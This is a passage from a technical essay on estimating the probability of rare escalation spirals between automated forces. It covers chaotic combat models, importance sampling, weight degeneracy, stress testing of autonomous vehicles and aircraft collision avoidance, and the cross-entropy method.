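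Each call for reinforcements brings 300 troops after a delay of 70 time steps, and each side can make five calls. Blue's troops are four times as effective as Red's, so the model resembles a large force attacking a small, well-prepared defence.

An added capability sometimes worsens the outcome for the side that gains it, which combat modellers call non-monotonicity. When Blue starts with 450 troops and Red's starting strength rises from 700 to 1,800, the winner changes back and forth many times. This doesn't happen when Blue starts with 900, where Red begins to win at about 2,800 troops and wins at every strength above that.

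The reinforcement rules explain how this can happen. Suppose Blue starts with 400 troops and Red with 1,600. The Red-to-Blue ratio is exactly 4, so Blue calls for reinforcements at once. If Red starts with ten fewer troops, the ratio is 3.975 and reaches 4 only after five time steps. Red's extra ten troops therefore bring Blue's 300 reinforcements forward by five steps. This changes when Red crosses its own thresholds, which changes Blue's next call, and so on.

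Dewar and colleagues traced the reversals to chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they dominate the result. Vinyard measured this growth in a version of the model without withdrawal by computing the same battle once in ordinary 17-digit computer arithmetic and once with more digits. After 3,278 time steps, the two force ratios differed by more than 1, enough to trigger a reinforcement in one computation but not the other. Each additional digit postponed this divergence by about 224 steps, so an error grows roughly tenfold every 224 steps. States saved for splitting should therefore keep every digit, because replays from rounded states may not match the original run.

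Like reinforcements, a defender's withdrawal rule can cause this problem. *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002) examines the discontinuity such a rule creates and finds all three behaviours named in its title. The problem also occurs in large models. Vinyard reports that analysts found non-monotonic results in Vector-in-Command, a large US Army model, and that its code and data turned out to be correct.

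Critics replied that the rules were unrealistic. Cooper pointed out that the model's commanders ignore their own reserves when deciding whether to withdraw, and that the reversals disappear once the commanders count those reserves. Huber and Tolk largely removed the reversals by giving commanders rules tied to their mission. This is a good objection to the RAND model as a representation of human command, but it is weaker for automated forces, because the simulation should use the real controller's rules, even if they ignore reserves.

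The 1997 journal version of *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* notes that many modellers who claim no absolute accuracy still trust their models to show which of two systems is better, and that this requires monotonic outcomes. If an analyst finds that a more cautious controller halves P, the result could be an accident of one set of starting conditions, so the analyst should check whether it holds under small changes to them.

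### Where the randomness goes

Adding randomness may reduce the reversals, since it averages over neighbouring battles, but modellers have disagreed about whether it does. In the debate that Vinyard recounts, Louer said that random decision thresholds had helped make an Army model less erratic in the 1970s. Allen, Gillogly and Dewar answered with a case in which random thresholds made the reversals worse, and Cooper objected that other limits in their model had masked the effect of those thresholds. Lucas (1997) concluded in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* that where randomness is added, and how much, can have substantial consequences.

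Vinyard's thesis, which Lucas supervised, tested this on the RAND model. Vinyard first searched the deterministic version broadly, making 144 maps of battle outcomes by varying matching pairs of Blue and Red parameters, and found reversals in 78 of them. He then tried 64 combinations of random and fixed parameters, running each battle 1,000 times at each of 69,451 pairs of starting strengths. An index that rises as outcomes become less monotonic was 15.2 million for the original model. Randomising the starting strengths, the reinforcement delay and the number of reinforcements available raised it to 87 million. Randomising the loss rates, the decision thresholds and the size of each reinforcement lowered it to about 700, with the loss rates contributing most.

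A low index makes results easier to interpret, but not necessarily more accurate. Vinyard chose the best combination mainly by minimising the index, then checked it against common sense. An analyst estimating P should put randomness where the real forces have it, even if that makes the results harder to interpret.

These studies concern who wins, and a win by either side is rarely as improbable as one in a million. Rare events are even more sensitive, as the ladder shows. Suppose the probability of an upward move takes one of two equally likely values that average 0.3. The simulation can redraw the value at every move, as with momentary sensor noise, or draw it once per encounter, as with weather or the alert level.

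| Possible values | P if redrawn at every move | P if drawn once per encounter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.29 or 0.31 | 5.83 in 100 million | 8.1 in 100 million |
| 0.25 or 0.35 | 5.83 in 100 million | 1.8 in a million |
| 0.20 or 0.40 | 5.83 in 100 million | 75 in a million |

In the last row, moving one random draw from inside the loop to the start of the run multiplies P by about 1,300. Averages would not reveal the difference, as with the one-in-a-million fault on the ladder. Data from whole encounters might reveal it, because escalating moves would cluster in some encounters and be scarce in others.

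### The opponent as an assumption

An analyst can test one side's controllers by running their code. The opponent's code is usually secret, may change with the next update, and may have wartime settings that nobody has observed. Peacetime incidents reveal something about the opponent's first response but very little about what it would do after 30 launches, which determines whether a spiral continues. The opponent's policy in the simulation is therefore an assumption, however much intelligence supports it.

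Older combat models often hid this assumption in a script. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver complained in *Combat Modeling Issues* that work with high-level models depended unreasonably on scripted use of forces, which needed repeated tuning and did not adapt enough to events. A scripted opponent is particularly unsuitable here because its actions don't respond to the other side's, so the simulation has no feedback loop between the two forces.

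The ladder shows how much depends on the choice. Let side A raise the exchange with probability 0.3, as before, and side B with probability b. B always moves from odd-numbered rungs and A from even-numbered ones, so the earlier derivation needs only a different ratio at alternate steps. It gives

P = b(R − 1)/(R¹⁰ − 1), where R = (0.7/0.3) × (1 − b)/b, provided R is not 1.

| B's probability of raising | P |
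| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3.3 in 10 billion |
| 0.3 | 5.83 in 100 million |
| 0.4 | 3.6 in a million |
| 0.5 | 1.4 in 10,000 |

The simplest declaration names one opponent policy, as in "P is 5.83 in 100 million against an opponent that raises with probability 0.3." This is clear and checkable, but it gives no guarantee if the opponent follows a different policy. It is most useful when the policy is based on evidence, such as published doctrine or a captured system.

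A weighted set assigns a probability to each of several possible opponent policies. Suppose analysts give a 60% chance to b = 0.2, 30% to b = 0.3 and 10% to b = 0.5. The weighted average is 1.4 in 100,000, and the most aggressive policy contributes 99.9% of it. Halving that policy's weight would halve P, so the result depends almost entirely on one person's or committee's judgement about the least likely opponent. The average also combines the randomness of encounters with the analysts' uncertainty about which policy the opponent uses. If the opponent uses the aggressive policy, one encounter in 7,200 will become a spiral. Under either of the other policies, the rate is far below one in a million. The average, one in 72,000, is therefore not the rate for any of the three policies. A report that uses a weighted set should publish the weights and the separate result for each policy.

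The third option is to declare a constrained class, such as every policy that never raises with probability above 0.4, including policies that remember earlier moves. On the ladder, raising always makes a spiral more likely, so the worst policy in the class raises with probability 0.4 every time, and P is at most 3.6 in a million. For real forces, the constraints could be magazine size, launch rate and sensor range, which are usually easier to establish than software. The worst policy is harder to find for real forces, because the most aggressive one might, for example, empty its magazines early and produce fewer spirals than another. A bound for the whole class therefore needs a separate argument.

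### Combining cheap and detailed simulators

A detailed simulator follows individual missiles, sensors and messages. A simpler one, which needs less computation, tracks totals or reduces the exchange to a model like the ladder. Davis and colleagues consider totals a reasonable approximation when many small opposing processes, such as fire and counterfire, average out over time and across many battles. They say the approximation fails when one side can consistently exploit an advantage in range, and that it is often unclear when it holds. A spiral is by definition a departure from the average, so a simpler model of escalation should keep the randomness in each response even if it leaves out the terrain.

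Davis and colleagues recommend families of models at different levels of detail, each used to calibrate the others. For spirals, an analyst could measure the controllers' responses to a single hostile act in the detailed simulator and use the distribution of those responses in a branching process, which would then estimate P in seconds. The analyst could also simulate a few complete exchanges in detail to check whether later responses follow the same distribution, since low ammunition or damaged sensors may change it.

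The two simulators can also share the estimate itself. Every spiral in the detailed model either also occurs in the cheap model, when both receive the same random inputs, or it doesn't. So

P(detailed) = P(cheap) × P(detailed, given cheap) + P(detailed but not cheap).

Suppose the fast model gives one spiral per million runs, and 60 of 200 of those spirals are still spirals when rerun in the detailed model. The first term is then 3 in 10 million. The second term covers spirals that the fast model misses, and it's much harder to estimate. Ten thousand detailed runs without a spiral would only show with 95% confidence that the missed spirals are rarer than about 3 in 10,000, which is a thousand times the first term. The analyst needs a rare-event method for the second term too, or a good reason to think it is small.

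Multilevel Monte Carlo, a method mathematicians have developed in other fields, divides computation between coarse and fine approximations. It starts with a coarse estimate and adds estimated corrections from finer approximations, which makes it different from multilevel splitting. Suppose making each run ten times as accurate takes 100 times the computation. Cutting the total error tenfold then takes about 10,000 times the computation with ordinary sampling, but about 1,000 times with the multilevel method. In *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities*, Aylwin and Pinto (2026) improve on this by concentrating the finer runs near the threshold between failure and safety, where the approximations are most likely to disagree.

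Their proof assumes that the approximation error shrinks at a known rate for every input. This is reasonable for the equations they study, but the error may not shrink this way in an engagement simulation with threshold rules. In the RAND model, a difference of ten troops can change the winner, and so could the error from leaving out a little detail. Before relying on a faster, less detailed simulator, an analyst should run it and the full one on the same inputs and check how often they disagree, especially in the runs that escalated furthest.

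## Importance sampling: making escalation common and correcting for it

Naive Monte Carlo does badly on the ladder because nearly all its runs die out after a few moves. Importance sampling makes spirals common in the simulation, then gives each one less weight to correct for the change. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces its use for small probabilities to work on nuclear shielding published in 1950 by Herman Kahn, who later described the escalation ladder.

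### The estimator

Write p(ω) for the probability of a run ω under the original model, and let 1(ω) be 1 if the run is a spiral and 0 if it isn't. Then P is the sum of p(ω) 1(ω) over all possible runs. Now choose a proposal distribution q, and multiply and divide each term by q(ω):

P = Σ q(ω) × 1(ω) × p(ω)/q(ω).

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q. The quantity being averaged is 1(ω)W(ω), where W(ω) = p(ω)/q(ω) is the likelihood ratio, or weight. The analyst therefore draws n runs from q, scores each spiral with its weight and every other run with zero, and takes the mean:

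estimate = (1/n) × [1(ω₁)W(ω₁) + … + 1(ωₙ)W(ωₙ)].

If q can produce every spiral the original model can, each term has expected value P and the estimate is unbiased. If q cannot produce some of those spirals, they never enter the sum, and the estimate is too low on average, however many runs the analyst makes.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, write a run's weight as the ratio for the starting conditions times one ratio for each later step. This product is easy to compute because the simulator only has to multiply in a factor whenever it makes an altered draw.

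The precision depends on the second moment M, the average of 1(ω)W(ω)² over runs drawn from q:

relative error = √((M/P² − 1)/n).

When we sample with the original probabilities, every weight is 1, M equals P, and the formula reduces to the naive one. A good proposal makes M as close as possible to P², its smallest possible value.

M equals P² exactly when every run is a spiral and all the weights are equal. The proposal that achieves this is q*(ω) = 1(ω)p(ω)/P, the original model restricted to its spirals. Every run then has weight P, so a single run gives the exact answer. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013) point out in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that writing down this zero-variance proposal requires P, the unknown probability.

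The ideal proposal for the ladder moves up from rung i with probability 0.3 h(i+1)/h(i), where h(i) is the known probability of reaching the top from rung i. This is 1 at rung 1, where a downward move would end the run, then 0.79 at rung 2, 0.73 at rung 3, and very nearly 0.7 from about rung 6 upwards. Anyone who can calculate these numbers already has P, but they show that a good proposal's typical runs should look like the original model's spirals.

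### Altering both sides of the ladder, then one

The ideal probabilities suggest an easy substitute: swap the original ones, so that every move goes up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3. Each upward move then multiplies the weight by 0.3/0.7 = 3/7, and each downward move multiplies it by 7/3. A run that gets from rung 1 to rung 20 has 19 more upward moves than downward ones, however much it wanders on the way, so every spiral has the same weight:

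(3/7)¹⁹ ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻⁷.

Under the swapped probabilities, 4/7 of runs reach the top, so the expected estimate is 4/7 × 1.02 × 10⁻⁷ = 5.83 × 10⁻⁸, the exact answer. The estimate varies only with the number of runs that reach the top, typically about 43 out of 75. Those 75 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%, whereas naive Monte Carlo needs 1.7 billion runs for the same precision.

Some analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Hesterberg advises against this for small probabilities. In the ladder, each run that falls to rung 0 has a weight of 7/3, so the divisor varies randomly with the number of these runs, and the 75 runs become about 410. Runs drawn to estimate one quantity can also give poor estimates of another. In Hesterberg's example with a bell curve, a proposal that cut the variance of a tail probability by a factor of 37 raised the variance of the estimated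 mean by a factor of 1,433. An analyst who also wants the average losses per encounter should estimate them from separate runs.

Now suppose the analyst can alter only side A's draws, perhaps because side B's controller came as a sealed program. A raises with probability 0.7 and B still raises with probability 0.3. The second moment follows from a recursion like the one for h. Let m(i) be the second moment for a run now on rung i, with m(0) = 0 and m(20) = 1. B moves from odd rungs and A from even ones, so

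m(i) = 0.3 m(i+1) + 0.7 m(i−1) for odd i,

m(i) = (0.3²/0.7) m(i+1) + (0.7²/0.3) m(i−1) for even i.

The solution is m(1) = 0.03 × (3/7)¹⁸, or about 7.1 in a billion. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 210 million runs, only eight times fewer than naive Monte Carlo needs.

Under this proposal, 3% of runs reach rung 20, but most of these spirals are unlike those in the original model. In an average one, A's moves add up to a climb of about 40 rungs and B's moves undo 21 of them, and a run like that has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. In the original model, A contributes about 9 rungs to a spiral and B about 10. The proposal seldom produces spirals of that kind because B still raises only three times in ten. A study of 10,000 runs would usually underestimate the probability of a spiral, even though it would contain about 300 of them.

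A gentler change to A's draws works better, but no fixed setting for A alone comes close to altering both sides:

| A raises with probability | B raises with probability | Runs for 10% relative error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 billion |
| 0.58 (the best fixed value for A alone) | 0.3 | 8.3 million |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 210 million |
| 0.72 | 0.3 | no number is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 75 |

In the fourth row the second moment is infinite. Long runs in which A keeps backing down and B keeps raising are extremely unlikely under that proposal, but their squared weights grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance, and both happen in this small model.

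A spiral needs unlikely draws from both sides, so the proposal distribution has to make them more likely on both. A test team, however, usually has full access to only one side's software and treats the other side as background. If the other side's controller is sealed, the team can alter its sensor readings, but this is enough only if the controller's responses depend mainly on those readings. Otherwise the team may be able to change the sampling on only one side, as in the one-sided rows of the table.

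### How weights degenerate

Every draw on the ladder affects whether the exchange escalates, but an engagement simulation also contains thousands of draws that have little to do with escalation, and altering their probabilities makes the estimate worse. Suppose an analyst who has swapped the ladder's probabilities also raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.7 in k other draws that have no effect on the exchange, such as the reactions of patrols elsewhere. Each of these k draws multiplies M by 0.3²/0.7 + 0.7²/0.3, or about 1.76.

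| Irrelevant draws altered | Runs for 10% relative error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 75 |
| 10 | 50,000 |
| 20 | 15 million |
| 30 | 4.2 billion |

With 29 or more irrelevant draws, the method is worse than naive Monte Carlo. With smaller changes in probability, the same problem appears after more draws. Raising a probability from 0.3 to 0.35 multiplies M by only 1.011 per draw, but a hundred such draws triple it and a thousand multiply it by about 56,000. Two forces of 50 drones each would make 6,000 draws in a minute if every drone made one random draw a second.

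Chen and colleagues state the general rule that if the one-step ratios are independent and identically distributed, the second moment of the weight is the one-step second moment raised to the power of the number of steps, so it grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves a similar result for evaluating one policy from runs generated by another. Under its assumptions, the variance of plain importance sampling grows at least exponentially with the length of the run, and the estimate, though unbiased, converges to zero.

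These two properties are compatible because each irrelevant draw in the example leaves the average weight at 1 but multiplies the typical weight by about 0.71. After 30 such draws, a typical weight is about 4 in 100,000, and the average stays at 1 only because of a few enormous weights, which a sample of ordinary size probably doesn't include.

Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) describes how, once the weights are divided by their sum, the largest typically approaches one and the rest approach zero, so a single run effectively determines the answer. A degenerate sample can also look precise. In *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent Markov chains*, a traditional fixed proposal gave tight confidence intervals that were inconsistent with one another. The intervals were tight because the samples lacked the rare "rogue" runs whose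 huge weights dominate the variance.

### Keeping the weights under control

The most direct remedy is to alter fewer draws. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) applied it to highway driving, where an automated car shares the road with many simulated human drivers. They first estimated from recorded driving how often a driver in a given situation makes each possible manoeuvre. At every second of the simulation, they multiplied each manoeuvre's frequency by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash, and added up the results for each vehicle. They altered the distribution of manoeuvres only for the vehicle with the highest total, which they called the critical vehicle, and altered no draws when no vehicle posed a threat.

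They altered between five and seven manoeuvres per mile, or about 1.6% of those made near the car. For one driving model, this cut the number of tests needed for the same precision from 43.9 million to 87,400, a factor of about 500. For another, it cut the number from 141 million to 23,200, a factor of about 6,000. They also ran the unaltered simulation and found that the weighted rates of all five crash types agreed with it. This agreement is stronger evidence for the method than a speed-up alone, because a biased method can also be fast.

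In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a third-party safety test on the same idea and treat the tested car as a black box. In *Part II* (2026), they report that the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. A crash about every 330 miles is hardly a rare event, so this result is weaker evidence of the method's power than Feng and colleagues' comparison.

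Such sparse changes would probably not be enough for an escalation spiral. Feng and colleagues justify them by noting that most crashes involve few vehicles for a short time, and that about 91.5% of fatal injuries in American crashes in 2018 came from crashes with only one or two vehicles. Each of their tests covered 400 metres, so it contained one or two altered manoeuvres on average. A spiral on the ladder takes about 44 moves, all of which matter. An analyst would therefore have to alter the two sides' successive reactions, but could still leave terrain, weather and distant units unchanged.

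A different safeguard is to keep some of the original model in the proposal. Hesterberg's defensive mixture draws a fraction λ of the runs from the original distribution p and the rest from a proposal q. The weight becomes

W = p/(λp + (1 − λ)q),

which can never exceed 1/λ. Hesterberg generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the one-sided ladder proposal needs about 30 million runs instead of 210 million, because the mixture removes the enormous weights. The two-sided proposal needs 95 instead of 75, a small premium for protection against a bad guess.

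This bound holds if the simulator chooses between p and q once, at the start of each run. Feng and colleagues instead mix p and q at each altered manoeuvre. With an even mix, each manoeuvre can at most double the weight, which is harmless when there are only one or two. Over 44 altered manoeuvres the bound is 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, so for a spiral the analyst should choose between p and q once per run.

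The proposal can also depend on the current state of the exchange. On the ladder, 3/7 of the runs under the swapped probabilities fall to rung 0 and contribute nothing. If the proposal always moves up from rung 1 and moves up with probability 0.7 from every other rung, every run reaches the top. The weights now vary slightly between runs, because each visit to rung 1 multiplies the weight by 0.3 instead of 3/7, but nine runs are enough for a relative error of 10%. The change introduces no bias, since a run that moves down from rung 1 can't become a spiral.

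*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) samples perception errors in a state-dependent way, which is closer to what an engagement simulation needs. Its test case has two cars that start 15 metres apart at 70 km/h, and a detector that sometimes misses the obstacle. A small neural network sets the altered error probabilities according to the distance between the cars. The paper compares this method with others, including a naive sampler that detects obstacles with 50% probability at any distance. The naive sampler probably causes more crashes, but like the one-sided ladder proposal, it has the fault of reaching them through sequences of errors that may be very unlikely in the original model.

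These techniques don't help if the analyst overlooks an entire route to a spiral. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) warn that methods that repeatedly update a single proposal distribution can concentrate on one kind of failure and miss others. Helal and Elvira instead use several proposals at once and weight each sample by the mixture of all of them.

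The ladder with a common cause shows how large the omission can be. One encounter in a million has a shared fault that raises the probability of an upward move to 0.6, which brings the total probability to about 3.9 in 10 million. An analyst who uses the swapped probabilities but leaves the fault at one in a million will almost certainly not see it in 75 runs, and will report about 5.8 in 100 million with a relative error of 10%, missing 85% of the risk. The estimator is still unbiased, because the estimate is far too high on the very rare occasions when the fault appears. A better design, which requires knowing about the fault, forces it in half the runs, leaves the upward probability at 0.6 in those, and swaps the probabilities in the other half. About 340 runs then give the total to within 10%.

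### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation has long experience with a comparable problem. Airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its successor, ACAS X, now has regulatory acceptance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews both. Evaluators usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

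Here the proposal distribution makes dangerous encounters more common. The original probabilities come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near each other. Analysts fitted the models used for ACAS X to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Katz and colleagues say that a suitable proposal can be hard to choose, and mention the cross-entropy method as a systematic way to learn one.

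Two aircraft that both carry TCAS are perhaps the nearest civilian counterpart to two automated forces, since each reacts to the other within the last minute before a possible collision. But the aircraft cooperate. One acts as leader and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other picks a compatible manoeuvre. In earlier simulations, TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft had it and about 62 if both did and their pilots followed its advice. With opposing weapons, automating the second side may well raise the risk. There is also no record of two automated forces fighting each other comparable to the nine months of aircraft tracks, so the weights would correct the estimate back to a model that is itself partly guesswork.

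### Searching for failures is a different task

Testers of aircraft and cars also use methods that look for failures without estimating how often they happen. The best known is adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) set out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. A reinforcement-learning program controls the simulation's random disturbances, such as sensor noise or the behaviour of other vehicles, and searches for the most probable sequence that causes a failure. One version needs access only to the simulator's random number generator, not its internal state. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, in encounters with two and three aircraft, and reported their findings to the developers.

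The probability of the likeliest failure can be much smaller than P, the total probability of failure. On the ladder, a perfect search would return 19 upward moves in a row, which accounts for only 0.2% of P. The share of a search's runs that end in failure doesn't estimate P either, because the search steers runs toward failure and the runs are not weighted to correct for that.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), applied this kind of search to the commercial planning software of the truck company Torc Robotics. Most earlier demonstrations had used simple academic driving models. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The noise follows a bell curve that widens with distance. Warner and colleagues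 set it to the worst a sensor could do and still meet its specification, rather than measuring it on real sensors.

They compared naive Monte Carlo, adaptive stress testing, and diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
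| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The comparison slightly favors the search methods, because each had 1,000 training runs before its 300 evaluation runs, and the team had also tuned the stress testing on the same planner. Both methods still found collisions that 2,000 ordinary runs had missed. The commercial planner was much harder to crash than a simple driving model, which crashed in 40.1% of its ordinary runs.

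Stress testing found many similar collisions, a problem Warner and colleagues call mode collapse. The noise that caused them was far less plausible than the noise behind the diffusion method's collisions, and it pushed the perceived position to the right before the collision when only a leftward error was needed. The diffusion method found only nine collisions, but they were more varied. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

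The study has "importance sampling" in its title but doesn't report a probability of collision. The 94.6% comes from runs in which a program trained to make the truck crash controlled its sensors. Estimating the probability from such runs would require weighting each collision by its likelihood ratio and averaging over all the runs. The very low log-probabilities suggest that the weights would be badly uneven, at least for stress testing.

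A search is most useful before estimating P, because it can find a route to a spiral that nobody had thought of, such as a jammed data link that makes both sides' radars report phantom launches. The analyst can then add a component for that route to the proposal and make new weighted runs. If the search finds nothing, P may still be far from zero, because the program may have kept to one unpromising approach instead of exploring others.

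## The cross-entropy method: learning where to sample

Anyone who knows the gambler's ruin could easily guess to swap the ladder's two probabilities, but an engagement simulation may have hundreds of random inputs and no obvious swap. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the late 1990s, uses the simulation's output to find a proposal distribution. The analyst runs the simulation, keeps the runs that escalated furthest, shifts the probabilities to make such runs common, and repeats until spirals appear regularly. The analyst then computes an ordinary importance-sampling estimate.

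### The closest proposal

The ideal proposal q*, the original model restricted to its spirals, is out of reach, but an analyst can look for the closest distribution within a family that is easy to sample from, such as all ladders with a fixed probability v of moving up. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(q*, q) = Σ q*(ω) ln[q*(ω)/q(ω)],

where the sum runs over all spirals. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q can't produce some spiral that q* can, which is also the case in which importance sampling gives too low an answer on average.

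Only one part of this expression depends on q, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising Σ q*(ω) ln q(ω), the average log-probability of a spiral under q. This is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit with spirals as the data. Kroese and colleagues prefer minimising the divergence to minimising the variance directly because the divergence problem often has a simple explicit solution.

On the ladder, a run with u upward and d downward moves has log-probability u ln v + d ln(1 − v). Spirals in the original model take 43.75 moves on average, 31.375 up and 12.375 down, so the best value is

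v = 31.375/43.75 ≈ 0.717.

The value 0.717 is close to 0.7, which gives every spiral the same weight. At 0.717 the weights vary a little, but more runs reach the top. Both values need about 75 runs for a relative error of 10%. The variance is smallest at about 0.71, which needs 72 runs.

Chan and Kroese remark in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that the two criteria lead to very similar proposals in many settings. But the proposals can differ when the analyst can alter only side A's moves, as with a sealed controller on side B. In the original model's spirals, A moves up 71.1% of the time, so the cross-entropy fit for A is 0.711. That is well above 0.58, the best fixed value for A alone, and just past the point where the variance becomes infinite.

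### The algorithm

The fit needs a sample of spirals, which the analyst lacks at the start, so the method fits to easier events first. This requires a score function that measures how close a run came to a spiral, such as the highest rung reached on the ladder.

1. Run a batch of simulations, using the original probabilities the first time.
2. Rank the runs by score.
3. Keep a top share, typically between 1% and 10%. The lowest score among the kept runs becomes the threshold, or the real threshold for a spiral if that is lower.
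4. Refit the proposal to the kept runs, weighting each by its likelihood ratio.
5. If the threshold is still short of a spiral, run a new batch from the refitted proposal and go back to step 2.
6. Otherwise, run a fresh final batch from the last proposal and compute the importance-sampling estimate from it alone.

For the ladder, step 4 sets v to the weighted number of upward moves in the kept runs divided by the weighted number of all their moves. With batches of 10,000 and a top share of 1%, two stages are enough. The expected results are:

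| Stage | Probability of moving up | Threshold | Runs that reach it | Refitted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | Rung 5 | 196 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.474 | Rung 20 | 155 | 0.717 |

The first refit stays below one half because nearly all the runs that reached rung 5 later fell back to rung 0, and each of those has one more downward move than upward moves. At 0.474, 1.5% of the next batch still reaches the top. Those spirals last about 124 moves on average, far longer than spirals under the original model. An unweighted refit to them would give 0.576, but the weights make the shorter spirals count more, which raises the value to 0.717.

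Learning therefore takes about 20,000 runs and the estimate itself about 75 more, compared with 1.7 billion for naive Monte Carlo.

The final estimate uses a fresh batch of runs because reusing the last learning batch would bias it. The runs in that learning batch came from the old proposal, so weighting them as if they came from the new one is wrong. Weighting them by the old proposal is better but still biased, because learning ends only when a batch contains enough spirals. With batches of 1,000 on the ladder, the second batch contains 15.5 spirals on average and must contain at least ten to end the learning. Batches that pass this test contain about 3% too many spirals on average. A fresh batch is not selected this way, so its estimate is unbiased whatever happened during learning, provided the last proposal can still produce every spiral. It can also be much larger. Kroese and colleagues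 suggest, for example, 1,000 runs for each learning batch and 100,000 for the final one.

Their worked example has several inputs of unequal importance. A project consists of ten activities whose durations average one unit each, and the rare event is that its longest chain of activities takes more than 20 units. With a top share of 10%, the threshold rose from 7.05 to 20 over five stages. The final proposal raised the average duration of one activity to 4.0, but raised that of another, which lies only on a chain of two activities, to 1.2. A final batch of a million samples gave a probability of 1.72 in a million with a relative error of 2%, while naive sampling with the same number of samples gave 3 in a million with a relative error of 60%.

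### Settings that decide whether it works

The top share must be small enough for the threshold to keep rising. If the analyst keeps the top 10% on the ladder, the fitted probability goes from 0.3 to 0.450, 0.474 and 0.483, and then the threshold sticks at rung 7 or 8. This failure is at least easy to notice. It happens because runs that reach a middle rung almost always fall back, so each refit gives a probability just below one half, and at such values fewer than one run in ten gets any higher. Kroese and colleagues say that, under certain technical conditions, an idealised version of the algorithm is guaranteed to finish if the share is small enough.

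A smaller share leaves fewer runs to fit, so it needs larger batches. With batches of 1,000, the second stage on the ladder has only about 15 spirals, and the fitted value is typically off by 0.05. That error is tolerable with one parameter, because any value from 0.65 to 0.75 needs at most about 210 final runs. But a proposal with hundreds of parameters can be fitted wrongly in far more ways.

Smoothing protects against an unlucky batch. The analyst moves only part of the way to the refitted value, for example to 0.8 times the new value plus 0.2 times the old one. Smoothing also slows the learning. On the ladder, it puts the second stage at 0.439 instead of 0.474. Only 0.2% of runs then reach rung 20, so the learning needs at least one more stage.

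The choice of family matters most. Chan and Kroese describe a trade-off between a family rich enough to resemble q* and one that is easy to sample from and evaluate. By default they use the original model's family with different parameters. A richer choice for the ladder is a separate probability for each rung. The best member of that family is q*, which has zero variance, but the analyst has to learn 19 numbers from the same few spirals. If a batch contains five spirals typical of the original model, there is about a one in six chance that all five go straight from rung 19 to rung 20. The refit then sets the upward probability at rung 19 to 1, and the estimate omits every spiral that steps back from there. Smoothing prevents this by keeping the probability below 1.

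*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) takes this richer approach for systems that make long sequences of decisions. Its proposal depends on the system's current state and minimises the same divergence. A state-dependent proposal is the natural form for an escalating exchange, since the reaction that matters after one hostile launch may differ from the one that matters after 30.

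### Several routes to a spiral

The most serious failure produces a stable, precise-looking estimate of only part of P. It can occur on the ladder with the one-in-a-million shared fault if the method learns the fault probability along with the others. The fault accounts for 85% of all spirals, so the right sampling probability is 0.85. But a first batch of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no fault. If it contains none, the refit sets the fault probability to zero, and no later batch can contain a fault.

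Starting with the fault in half the runs produces the opposite mistake. A third of the faulty runs in the first batch reach rung 20, while practically none of the normal ones do. All the kept runs are then faulty, so the refit sets the fault probability to 1, and the estimate misses the 15% of the risk that comes from the ordinary route. Smoothing keeps both routes possible but can leave one too rare to appear in the sample. Fitting a separate proposal to each known route and combining the results is safer.

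Routes to a spiral are harder to sample when nobody has identified them in advance. Suppose spirals happen when one side's clock is either far ahead of or far behind the other's. A bell curve has only one peak, so the best-fitting one would have to cover both groups, and many runs would sample the harmless errors in between. In a finite batch, one group usually has more runs or more heavily weighted ones, and the fitted curve may drift towards that group until it rarely samples the other.

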